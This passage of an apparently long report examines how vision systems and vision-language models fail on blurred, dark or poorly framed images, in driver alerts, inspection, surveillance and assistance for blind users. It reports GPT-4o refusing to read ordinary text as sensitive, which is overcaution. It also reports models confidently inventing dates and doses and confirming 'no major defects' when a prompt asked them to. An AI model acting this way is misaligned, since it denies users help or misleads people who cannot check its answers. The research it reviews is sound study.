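The senators also say that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from its data. They add that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds crash details from the public versions of its mandatory reports. The senators were pressing for stricter reporting rules and based much of their case on a news investigation, but Tesla acknowledges in its own safety report that lost connections and damaged equipment can affect its data.

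Tesla has kept much of its evidence out of public view. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argued that publishing the company's first response would help competitors and allow hostile parties to smear the brand. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but the secrecy leaves the public record with NHTSA's summary of the crashes and almost none of the data behind it. The record doesn't include the time between alert and impact for any of the nine crashes, so readers can't tell whether "immediately before" means half a second or three seconds.

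### After the September deadline

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include the questions about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes, the thresholds for alerts, and false alarms. Answers about timing intervals and the quieter alert were still due in August.

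As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or the closure of the case, and no public version of Tesla's answers seems to be available. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to some drivers in November 2026 and said that drivers needed to make 25 times fewer critical interventions. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company did not say what it was comparing the new version with. Fewer interventions would also not show that the warnings had improved, because a driver who gets no warning may not intervene.

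Tesla is also developing robotaxis based on FSD. These cars have no driver to alert, so they have to slow down, stop safely or get help from a remote operator. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked how the robotaxis would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow, and whether they would respond differently if the problem appeared during a ride. NHTSA later sent follow-up questions, and Tesla asked the agency to keep its entire reply confidential, according to the *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

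## What goes wrong in inspection and surveillance?

Inspection software looks for defects in products, pipes and bridges, and surveillance software looks for weapons or wanted people. Both search for something rare and usually report to a person who decides what to do. They can miss a defect or weapon without reporting any uncertainty, or raise an uncertain alarm that people treat as fact. Researchers have tested vision-language models on poor-quality inspection images but have seldom measured the models' confidence. The surveillance incidents below involve narrower systems, a weapon detector and a face search.

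### Blur and low light in the factory

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 410 photographs of 20 kinds of object, including cables, screws and circuit boards. Most of the models were small enough for a factory to run on its own hardware. The study added motion blur to half of the photographs, darkened the other half, and asked the same 4,510 multiple-choice questions about the originals and the damaged copies. Each cell shows accuracy on the originals, then on the damaged copies.

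| Model | Defects, one picture | Defects, with a flawless object for comparison | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 55.0% / 53.7% | 56.7% / 55.7% | 50.3% / 48.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.6% / 72.9% | 84.9% / 81.8% | 86.0% / 84.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 82.9% / 77.8% | 81.8% / 78.1% | 85.5% / 83.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 74.2% / 69.5% | 79.6% / 73.1% | 76.3% / 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1% / 85.6% | 86.8% / 86.3% | 97.1% / 96.2% |

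No model lost more than 3 points across all the questions when the photographs were degraded, but that average includes easy questions about what the object is, which blur and darkness barely affected. GPT-5 Nano lost 1 point on those questions but 5 to 7 points on the two kinds of defect question. Even so, most of the errors were present before the photographs were degraded. Qwen3-VL-4B, the best of the smallest models, got almost a quarter of the single-picture defect questions wrong with good photographs.

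The wording of a request can also make a model miss a defect. When asked neutrally whether a cable had any defects, one model described frayed copper wires. But when asked to confirm that the same cable had no major defects, a request a hurried inspector might well make, it replied "No major defects observed" and described intact insulation.

Arunan and colleagues scored accuracy and the quality of written answers, but not confidence. In their accuracy scoring, as in most corruption benchmarks, a model gets no credit for replying that a picture is too dark to judge.

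*VID-AD* (2026), a dataset that includes low-light and blurry photographs, suggests a way to make fault detection less sensitive to poor image quality. A vision-language model describes each photograph, and the detector compares the descriptions instead of the pixels. This method is better suited to faults that are easy to describe, such as a wrong number of objects, than to faint scratches.

### Why high accuracy can hide missed defects

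Suppose 20 of 10,000 parts on a production line are defective, and a detector finds 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the good parts. Suppose blur then halves the share of defects it finds, to 45%.

| System | Defects found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every part | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| Detector, sharp pictures | 18 of 20 | 499 | 95.0% | 92.5% |
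| Detector, blurred pictures | 9 of 20 | 499 | 94.9% | 70% |

Blur makes the detector miss nine more defects but lowers its accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. The useless system has the highest accuracy, and it would also look perfectly calibrated if it always stated 99.8% confidence.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defects found and the share of good parts passed, reveals the problem. It does not show how much work the false alarms create. If π is the share of parts that are defective, s the share of defects found and f the share of good parts flagged, then

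$$P(\text{defect}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

When the pictures are sharp, 3.5% of the parts the detector flags have a real defect. An inspector would check about 29 flagged parts to find each one, and might start to dismiss alarms.

Benchmarks often contain far more defects than a factory would. At most 100 of the 410 photographs in RobustMAD can show flawless objects, because the researchers chose five photographs for each condition of each object. Its scores therefore can't predict how many defects a model would miss on a real line. Damage is also rare in infrastructure, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) cites earlier work that treats this rarity as a fundamental problem for inspection data.

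*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of drone photographs of power lines, gives models an explicit option to abstain, so it can count invented findings separately from refusals. A single accuracy figure would combine the two.

### Confidence in defect detectors

When defects are rare, it is also harder for a model to learn how confident to be. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) explains that a classifier trained on few defects can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of defect, especially when conditions change.

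Some systems report too little confidence instead. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) describes tests in which CLIP, which matches pictures to text, sorted parts accurately after it received a few labelled examples. But its defect probabilities clustered near 50% for both good and defective parts. These probabilities come from comparing similarity scores, so 0.31 for "defective" and 0.29 for "good" would give a defect probability of only 50.5%. If defective parts reliably get slightly higher probabilities than good ones, rescaling could make the probabilities useful.

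An underconfident classifier can also create too much work for reviewers. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) sends an image to a human reviewer when a surface-defect classifier's confidence is below 0.90. This caught both of the classifier's errors, but people had to review 237 of about 270 images. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. Two errors are too few to justify that threshold, though, and the images came from the same source as the training data. If images from a production line were dim or blurred, the classifier might give wrong answers with higher confidence.

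*LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) found a more encouraging pattern. A small model on a drone marks the power lines in each picture, and a larger vision-language model judges whether the marking is reliable. The larger model's confidence fell appropriately as the pictures got worse. It may be easier for a model to assess another system's output than its own.

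### Pipes, bridges and power lines

Poor images are normal in some infrastructure work. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) lists low light, blur, water, deposits and blocked views among the common problems in sewer video.

Shrinking a good photograph can also erase a defect before the model interprets the image. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that many vision encoders shrink pictures to 224 or 336 pixels a side. A 640-by-640 picture then keeps at most 28% of its pixels, and a crack two pixels wide shrinks to about one. Some newer models accept much larger images. The paper also warns that general models write fluent reports with wrong maintenance codes, wrong levels of urgency and references to procedures that don't exist. A maintenance planner who receives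 only the report would have no reason to suspect the picture was inadequate.

A robot can respond to doubt by taking another picture. *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (2025) tested this in a culvert, a channel that carries water under a canal or road. A vision-language model picked out suspect areas, and the robot photographed them again. In a test of only eight scenes, the model's first choices agreed with human judgements 68% of the time. After the second look, its descriptions of defects in five scenes scored 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 3. The model identified the same damaged joint in five different pictures, which is better evidence than five replies about one picture but does not show how many defects it missed.

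A bridge inspector has to combine dozens of pictures taken from different positions. *BridgeEQA* (2025) points out that earlier tests did not cover this whole process, from finding the relevant pictures to rating a component by official standards. A test on single photographs can't show whether a model would detect that every view of one joint is blurred.

### A bag of crisps and a cancelled alert

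Omnilert Gun Detect searches security video for objects that look like guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police drew their guns, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that they found only the crisp packet. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) and a later report in The Banner describe the sequence of events.

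| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert, which its own staff have reviewed, to school officials and police |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | School safety staff and a police representative see no threat and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | Police arrive, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

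People had correctly rejected the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived, but their decision did not reach everyone who needed it. The principal had opened a link in the original text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds. By then, the alert, which had originally flagged a possible gun for review, had been reported as a person with a weapon.

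The software may also have overstated the danger. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) reports that four students sued in November 2026, alleging that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If that number were calibrated, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would involve a gun.

The inspector general's figures give some reason to doubt it. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district required police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 required police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews notes that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The published figures don't separate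 alerts by score, so nobody can use them to check what a 90% score meant.

There is no good evidence that poor image quality caused the alert. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, blamed "the peculiarity of the lighting", the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general pointed to the position and angle of Allen's hand and, according to Matthews, the object's reflective surface. Neither account describes the picture as blurred, too dark or heavily compressed. The same images were also clear enough for trained staff to dismiss the threat within two minutes.

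Omnilert and the school district say that the system worked as intended, because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. That fairly describes the software's task, but human review protects people only if its result reaches everyone who received the alert. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The cancellation was correct but did not reach the person who needed it in time.

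The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and retrained its administrators. The students want a court to bar the district and police from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

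### When a detector gives no alert

In January 2025, the same company's system failed to detect a handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student shot and killed a 16-year-old girl. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson for the schools blamed the location and the position of the cameras, and said the system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived later.

A missing alert can mean that there is no gun or that no camera has a usable view of one, and school staff cannot tell which. To show staff this uncertainty, the system would have to report blocked, dark or distant views separately. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. No court has established those claims, and the school's explanation is about the cameras' position, not blurred or dark images.

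### A blurry still and a wrongful arrest

The poor quality of the image in Robert Williams's case is well documented. After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, police took a "blurry, low-quality still" from its security video, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, an account by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him. The Michigan State Police ran a face search, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours.

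A face search compares the still with stored photographs and returns those that look most similar, so it can return a candidate even when the thief is not in the collection. As in factory inspection, false alarms are common because true matches are rare. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in 100,000, a search of 10 million photographs would produce about 100 false matches. Blur removes details that distinguish one face from another, so it probably makes false matches more likely. The published accounts do not describe a search with a sharper picture, so they can't show whether blur caused this match.

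The result was described as a "possible match", which warned police that it was a lead and not an identification. Techdirt's *Detroit Man Secures $300,000 Payout For False Facial Recognition Arrest* reports that the technology's provider had also told police never to treat a match alone as grounds for arrest. Investigators disregarded both warnings. The match was the only evidence they produced, and Detroit police later called their own work "shoddy", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

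Detroit changed its facial recognition rules in two steps. In August 2023, after a woman said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, the police chief said officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, Fortune (2024) reported. The 2024 settlement with Williams then barred arrests and identity line-ups based solely on a software match, according to The Week's *Why are facial recognition technology rules changing in Detroit?* A court can enforce the agreement for four years, says the ACLU of Michigan.

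These rules require police to find evidence that doesn't depend on the face-recognition search, but they don't make searching with a blurry still image more accurate. The settlement also requires Detroit police to review their face-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence.

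## What do blind users receive when their photographs are poor?

A blind person who photographs a tin of food often cannot tell that the picture is blurred or cuts off half of the label. They also cannot check the assistant's answer by looking at the tin, as a driver or an inspector could by looking at the scene, so they often rely on the assistant alone to flag a photograph that is too poor to trust.

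### Photographs taken without sight

Much of the research uses pictures from VizWiz, a phone app released in 2011. Users took a picture, recorded a spoken question about it and received an answer, usually from a person. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) published more than 31,000 of these questions with their pictures and ten new answers to each from crowd workers. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the replies were one of these two. Examples include "What type of pills are these?" and "When is the expiration date?"

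The dataset probably underrepresents the medicine labels that blind people photograph. Before publishing it, the researchers removed more than 7,000 questions to protect privacy or avoid indecent content, and counted prescriptions as private information.

The model scores from 2018 are now outdated. The best model had an accuracy of 0.475, compared with 0.75 for people, and models trained only on ordinary picture collections scored about 0.14. Gurari and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which questions were unanswerable. Average precision, a ranking score with a maximum of 100, was 64 with the picture alone and 71.7 with the question added. The picture alone therefore helped predict whether a question was unanswerable in this collection, where quality varied widely, but whether a photograph was good enough also depended on the question.

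### Blur, framing and rotation

Chiu, Zhao and Gurari later had five crowd workers check VizWiz photographs for blur, bad framing, rotation, obstruction and too much or too little light. Garg and colleagues used these labels to choose 1,859 photographs of household products. They kept only photographs that people could describe, so a correct answer was always possible. A model had to name the product, brand and variety correctly. The table shows how often four models from 2024 and 2025 did so.

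| Flaw | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Framing | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Blur | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57% | 67% | 36% | 19% |
| All three | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |

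About 59% of the flawed photographs had more than one flaw, so tests that apply one synthetic corruption at a time miss the most common case. The models also had different weaknesses. Rotation had little effect on GPT-4.1's performance but hurt Molmo's more than blur or bad framing did.

The wrong answers were often specific. Gemini described a blurred tin of kidney beans as "sliced strawberries in syrup" and gave the colour of the lettering. Llama identified it as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chili, and only GPT-4.1 was right. A blind user could not tell from those descriptions that the picture was blurred. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included an instruction to avoid vague language.

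### Instructions to decline

Garg and colleagues left out photographs that people could not describe. In their 2024 study, *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh and colleagues collected answers to 600 VizWiz questions, including 230 (38%) that crowd workers had marked unanswerable. The answers came from six models and from 20 people with experience describing images for blind users.

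The researchers compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers under three methods meant to encourage abstention. The first method told the model not to answer if the picture was too blurry, too bright, too dark, obstructed or badly framed. The second, self-correction, had the model look for problems in its answer and revise it. In the third, self-consistency, the model answered five times and GPT-4 picked the most consistent reply.

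The instruction worked best overall. In the table, recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. Each cell gives the result without the instruction, then the result with it.

| Source of answers | Recall | Precision | Share of all questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 47% / 56% |
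| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 / 0.84 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 23% / 50% |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 / 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 11% / 47% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 7% / 41% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.14 / 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 7% / 30% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.53 | 6% / 52% |
| Human describers | 0.57 | 0.68 | 32% |

On balance, the instruction helped LLaVA, which declined about 140 more unanswerable questions but also about 65 more answerable ones. GPT-4V was already cautious, and with the instruction it declined only about 14 more unanswerable questions but about 40 more answerable ones. Developers therefore need to test such an instruction on the model they use.

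Self-correction and self-consistency helped much less. LLaVA's recall was 0.23 with self-correction and 0.29 with self-consistency. In one example, choosing the most consistent reply could easily discard a warning about blur. A user asked which side of a control turned off an oven, and Gemini, which had also received the abstention instruction, answered "left" twice, "right" twice and "too blurry to tell" once.

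These scores are approximate. The human describers answered 99 of the 230 "unanswerable" questions, often because most crowd workers had given up on a picture that was partly readable. Huh and colleagues also counted a reply as an abstention if any sentence in it said the question could not be answered. "It might be pasta sauce, but I can't read the label" would therefore count the same as a flat refusal, although a user may find it much more helpful.

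The models also differed in how often they explained the problem. On the unanswerable questions, 67% of GPT-4V's ordinary answers mentioned image quality and 63% suggested taking a better photograph or finding the answer another way. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 7%. The human describers mentioned image quality in 50% of their answers but made a suggestion in only 27%.

### Warnings can cost trust

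Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people judged 360 of the answers by GPT-4V, Gemini and the human describers. Sighted judges who could see the picture rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than those from the other two sources. Blind judges found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 out of 1.

In interviews, the blind judges said that detail made an answer seem more correct and that expressions of uncertainty affected their trust. GPT-4V and the describers often mentioned poor image quality, while Gemini rarely did. The judges trusted Gemini's short answers despite their lack of detail. When one user asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese, GPT-4V replied that the picture was too blurry, while Gemini gave a date in 2023. The VizWiz photographs were taken in the early 2010s, so Gemini almost certainly invented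 the date.

A developer who measured only users' trust might therefore prefer the assistant that gives fewer warnings. But the judges did not want a warning every time. They often took poor photographs and found repeated remarks about blur unnecessary unless the remark explained why the assistant could not answer.

### Two weeks with an assistant app

Be My AI and Seeing AI are among the apps that blind people use most to identify products. Their makers do not give researchers access to usage data, so Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues built a similar app using GPT-4o for *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026). Over two weeks in late 2024, twenty experienced users submitted 551 photographs to it and asked 626 follow-up questions.

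The app's first description of a photograph was usually good, and 92% of the descriptions contained no false detail. It did much worse on follow-up questions. The researchers scored its replies to the 549 questions they judged answerable from the photograph.

| Reply | All answerable questions | Questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or partially correct | 346 (63%) | 64 (41%) |
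| Wholly or partly false | 122 (22%) | 54 (35%) |
| Declined | 59 (11%) | 28 (18%) |
| Ignored or lost to a technical fault | 22 (4%) | 10 (6%) |

When the app did answer a question about text, its answer contained false information 46% of the time. Some errors were small but important, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. The app also gave wrong cooking times and temperatures.

Many of the refusals were unrelated to image quality. GPT-4o refused most often to read text because it treated the content as sensitive, but it did so inconsistently. It read out one person's salary letter but refused to read another's mail. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that when text was unreadable, the app "still attempted to provide confident-sounding answers" instead of declining. They don't report how many times this happened, and they did not score replies to the 77 questions they considered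 unanswerable. The study therefore shows that confident misreading occurred in everyday use, but not how often poor photographs caused it.

Users nevertheless rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the error rates may not apply to current assistants.

### How users catch mistakes

Users mostly catch errors from what they already know. In the interview study *More Than Just Access* (2026), one participant caught a wrong measurement because he knew the subject, but the system had not flagged any doubt. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes other strategies from earlier research. People learn which mistakes an app tends to make, notice objects that don't fit the setting (such as an accordion in a kitchen), and ask a sighted person when the stakes are high.

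These strategies work poorly when the wrong answer is plausible. A user may doubt an app that reports an accordion in the kitchen, but has little reason to doubt one that mistakes pears for peaches. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants detected only half of an app's mistakes about common foods, even when they could try again. More than half of Garg and colleagues' 86 survey respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One person in the diary study gradually stopped checking after the app had been right many times.

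*Surfacing Variations* proposes showing users where several models' descriptions disagree. This would have helped with the blurred photo of kidney beans, because the four models named four different foods. It would have helped less with a badly framed photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero. Three models called it Pepsi and GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper, so a user who trusted the majority would have been wrong.

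Another approach lets users explore the picture by touch, in layers. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) reports that blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they did this with a system called ImageExplorer. Scepticism is useful when a description is wrong, but users still need a way to find the right answer.

### Help with taking another photograph

Two thirds of the survey respondents who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of getting a description. Most needed two or three pictures, and nearly half said the process took two to four minutes.

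Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Fourteen respondents praised this feature, and 27 had mixed or negative experiences. One called finding the barcode "a game of hot and cold". The beeps may also lead users to fit a whole packet into the picture when only a small part of the label matters.

Be My AI gives feedback after the user has taken a picture. It may ask for another or suggest calling a volunteer, and users can ask it whether the picture is out of focus. Of the 47 people who commented on this feedback, 26 had positive experiences. Others found that it didn't identify the fault, and one wrote that it was "tough to figure out sometimes if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue". Respondents also rated how well their tools helped them assess each kind of flaw, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent). The ratings for the different flaws ranged from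 2.1 to 2.8.

More specific advice could make a large difference. All four models in Garg and colleagues' test failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, rotated picture that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four identified it in another picture that was also blurred and rotated but showed the whole "M". Telling the user to move the phone slightly to one side might have been enough.

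Users in the diary study wanted this kind of advice. Two suggested that the app should notice when a receipt is upside down and tell the user to keep the phone still and turn the receipt. Another wanted continuous guidance until the object was centred. Even good directions won't help everyone, since some survey respondents have other disabilities that make it hard to hold a phone steady.

Live video should make such guidance easier because the model can respond while the user moves the camera. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) reports that blind people increasingly use live assistants such as ChatGPT's voice mode, Gemini Live and Meta AI, for example to find dirt on a floor. However, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4o prototypes handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when users were moving and needed spatial guidance, which users also need when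 aiming a camera at a label.

### Medicine, food and street crossings

The survey and the diary study record many errors but few injuries. The table separates the mistakes from their reported consequences.

| Subject | Mistake | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | Completely different from the name on the packet | No injury described |
| Medicine dose | 200 mg instead of 100 mg | None recorded |
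| Tinned fruit | Pears identified as peaches | Fear of an allergic reaction |
| Cheese | "No visible blue mold" | A friend saw the mould |
| Skin lotion | Wrong variety | A white film on the user's skin |
| Aircraft seat | Wrong number | Confusion while boarding |

Only the last two describe actual harm, and it was minor. The respondent who mentioned the pears has a husband who is allergic to peaches. Mistaking pears for peaches would only have kept him from eating safe fruit, but mistaking peaches for pears could have made him ill. It is also unclear from the reports whether poor photographs caused these errors.

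The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety. Participants in the diary study were told not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and someone who takes the wrong dose may never learn of the app's mistake. One survey respondent discovered a medicine error only because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Some respondents now avoid AI for dangerous tasks and instead ask a person or use ScripTalk, a device that reads prescription information aloud from a radio chip on the package.

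Having no information can also cause harm. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report* covers about 100 people who had trouble reading medicine labels. Nearly all described serious consequences, including illness, emergency visits and hospital stays. The survey sought out people with such problems, so it cannot show how common these outcomes are, but it adds evidence that refusing to read a label can be harmful.

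Users already seem cautious about food dates. In the survey, only 23 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to check an expiry date, compared with 39 for a medicine label.

There is little direct evidence about crossing streets. One diary participant tested the app on a crossing light, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not report the result. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of Be My AI, found that relying on still pictures limited the app's help with navigation. Even if the photograph is sharp, a correct description of a traffic light may be out of date by the time the user hears it. The danger is plausible, but none of these studies reports an injury at a crossing.

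### A hedged guess or a refusal

Several users in the diary study preferred an uncertain answer to no answer. One suggested that the app say it "can't be too sure" and then give its most likely answer. Another had been refused answers to questions about emotion, gender and eye color, and wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats".

Other users dislike guesses that could cause damage. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a blind participant said, "Don't give me a confident guess like 'just reset it.'" A reset could erase the accessibility settings the participant depends on. The participant was talking about technical support, not photographs, and objected to a confident guess, so they might accept a hedged one.

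A hedged guess is most useful when the user can check it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an assistant could say it is moderately confident that fruit is ripe and advise the user to feel and smell it. Touch and smell can't distinguish a 100 mg dose from a 200 mg dose, so a guess with a caveat leaves the user as dependent on a pharmacist or sighted helper as a refusal would. It also adds the risk that the user remembers the number and forgets the caveat.

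Garg and colleagues noticed that many wrong descriptions were partly right, and they propose that models withhold only the doubtful parts. With the blurred tin, Llama could have given the brand, which it read correctly, and said that it could not read the contents. A user looking for beans would then know to take another photograph before opening the tin.

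## Which safeguards and rules cover unusable images?

A quality gate checks a photograph before the model interprets it, then accepts it, rejects it or prompts for another. It measures the picture's properties, such as sharpness, brightness or resolution, and doesn't use the model's confidence, so it can stop a nearly black photograph that the model would have interpreted with 90% confidence. In Ferdous's food test, stated confidence barely fell in severe low light, but measuring average brightness would probably have separated most of the dark pictures from the clean ones.

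### A gate in numbers

Suppose users send 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are unusable. The gate stops 80 of those and also rejects 45 usable ones.

| | Usable | Unusable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the model | 855 | 20 | 875 |
| Rejected | 45 | 80 | 125 |

Suppose also that the model misreads 5% of usable photographs and 80% of unusable ones, and always reports 90% confidence. Without the gate it makes 125 errors, and a confidence threshold of 80% stops none of them. With the gate it makes about 59 errors in 875 answers, so the error rate falls from 12.5% to 6.7%. About 43 of the remaining errors come from usable photographs, which the gate cannot prevent, so the system still needs a good confidence signal.

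But the gate also makes 45 people retake a photograph that was good enough. The share of unnecessary rejections rises when poor photographs are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unusable, the same gate would stop 8 of them and reject about 50 usable ones, so 86% of its rejections would be unnecessary.

How strict the gate should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If needlessly rejecting a usable photograph costs R and passing an unusable one costs L, the gate should reject a photograph when the probability q that it is unusable satisfies

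$$q > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

If accepting an unusable photograph does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary retake, the gate should reject any photograph with more than a 10% chance of being unusable. If the user has to travel to another town for the retake, and an unnecessary trip does as much harm as accepting an unusable photograph, the limit rises to 50%.

### What gates measure

The classic test for blur compares each pixel with its neighbours. For a pixel value I, the eight-neighbour Laplacian filter calculates

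$$\Delta I(x,y)=\sum_{\text{8 neighbours}} I \;-\; 8\,I(x,y)$$

The result is large at sharp edges and near zero in smooth areas, so its variance across the image falls as blur increases. *OpenMedReason* (2026), a collection of medical training data, kept only images with a variance of at least 60 and an effective resolution of at least 224 by 224 pixels.

A fixed floor like this can easily give the wrong result. A sharp photograph of a plain surface may fail because it has few edges. Independent noise with standard deviation σ, by contrast, adds 72σ² to the variance, so a standard deviation of one grey level out of 255 would lift a completely blank picture above 60. A gate that measured only sharpness could therefore pass a dark, noisy photograph.

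Trained gates can learn more complicated patterns. *Edges Before Embeddings* (Tran Thanh, 2026) describes a small classifier that uses a photograph and its Laplacian edge map to label the photograph sharp, blurred or uncertain. Uncertain images go to a larger model or a person. The fastest version takes about 7 milliseconds on one processor core. A slower version, which averages over five image sizes, caught 96% of blurred video frames, and 99.8% of the frames it labelled blurred were blurred. Training at 384 pixels a side instead of 128 improved the results more than any other change, which makes sense because shrinking a photograph hides its blur.

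Those scores leave out the frames the gate marked as uncertain. They also come from one collection of motion-blurred video and one training run, so they don't show how the gate would handle darkness, glare or a blurred document. Tran Thanh found that a threshold tuned on the validation images did not transfer, because the gate already scored perfectly on those images. He recommends setting the threshold on a sample of real traffic.

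A vision-language model can also screen out unusable images. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) describes a service that uses GPT-4o to check each photograph for ten things, including focus, lighting, obstruction and whether there is a plant in it. GPT-4o sometimes gives different answers when it checks the same photograph twice. The paper proposes replacing it with a small model trained to copy its decisions, with a target score of 88% for agreement on rejections. That score would measure agreement with GPT-4o's inconsistent decisions, and a photograph that both models accept may still be too poor for a diagnosis.

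Most gates don't use the question, but Ahmed and colleagues built one that scores the picture and the question together. Its AUROC for separating valid pairs from invalid ones was 0.99 when the picture was blank and 0.96 when it came from a different field, but only 0.82 when the wrong picture came from the same field. They did not design this gate to judge blur, but the result suggests that gates detect gross failures more reliably than unsuitable pictures that look plausible.

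Checking a model's answer is a weaker safeguard than checking the image. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority*, software checks a model's inspection reports for repeated phrases and missing damage terms, and a language model then assesses the text of those that pass. If a report is too repetitive, the software returns "Dirty or Noisy image", even though it has checked only the text. A fluent but wrong description of a blurred crack would probably pass both checks.

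### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google's screening system for diabetic eye disease shows that strict image-quality requirements can have drawbacks. The system grades photographs of the retina but rejects those it classifies as too poor in quality. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They write that before the system was introduced, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist for review.

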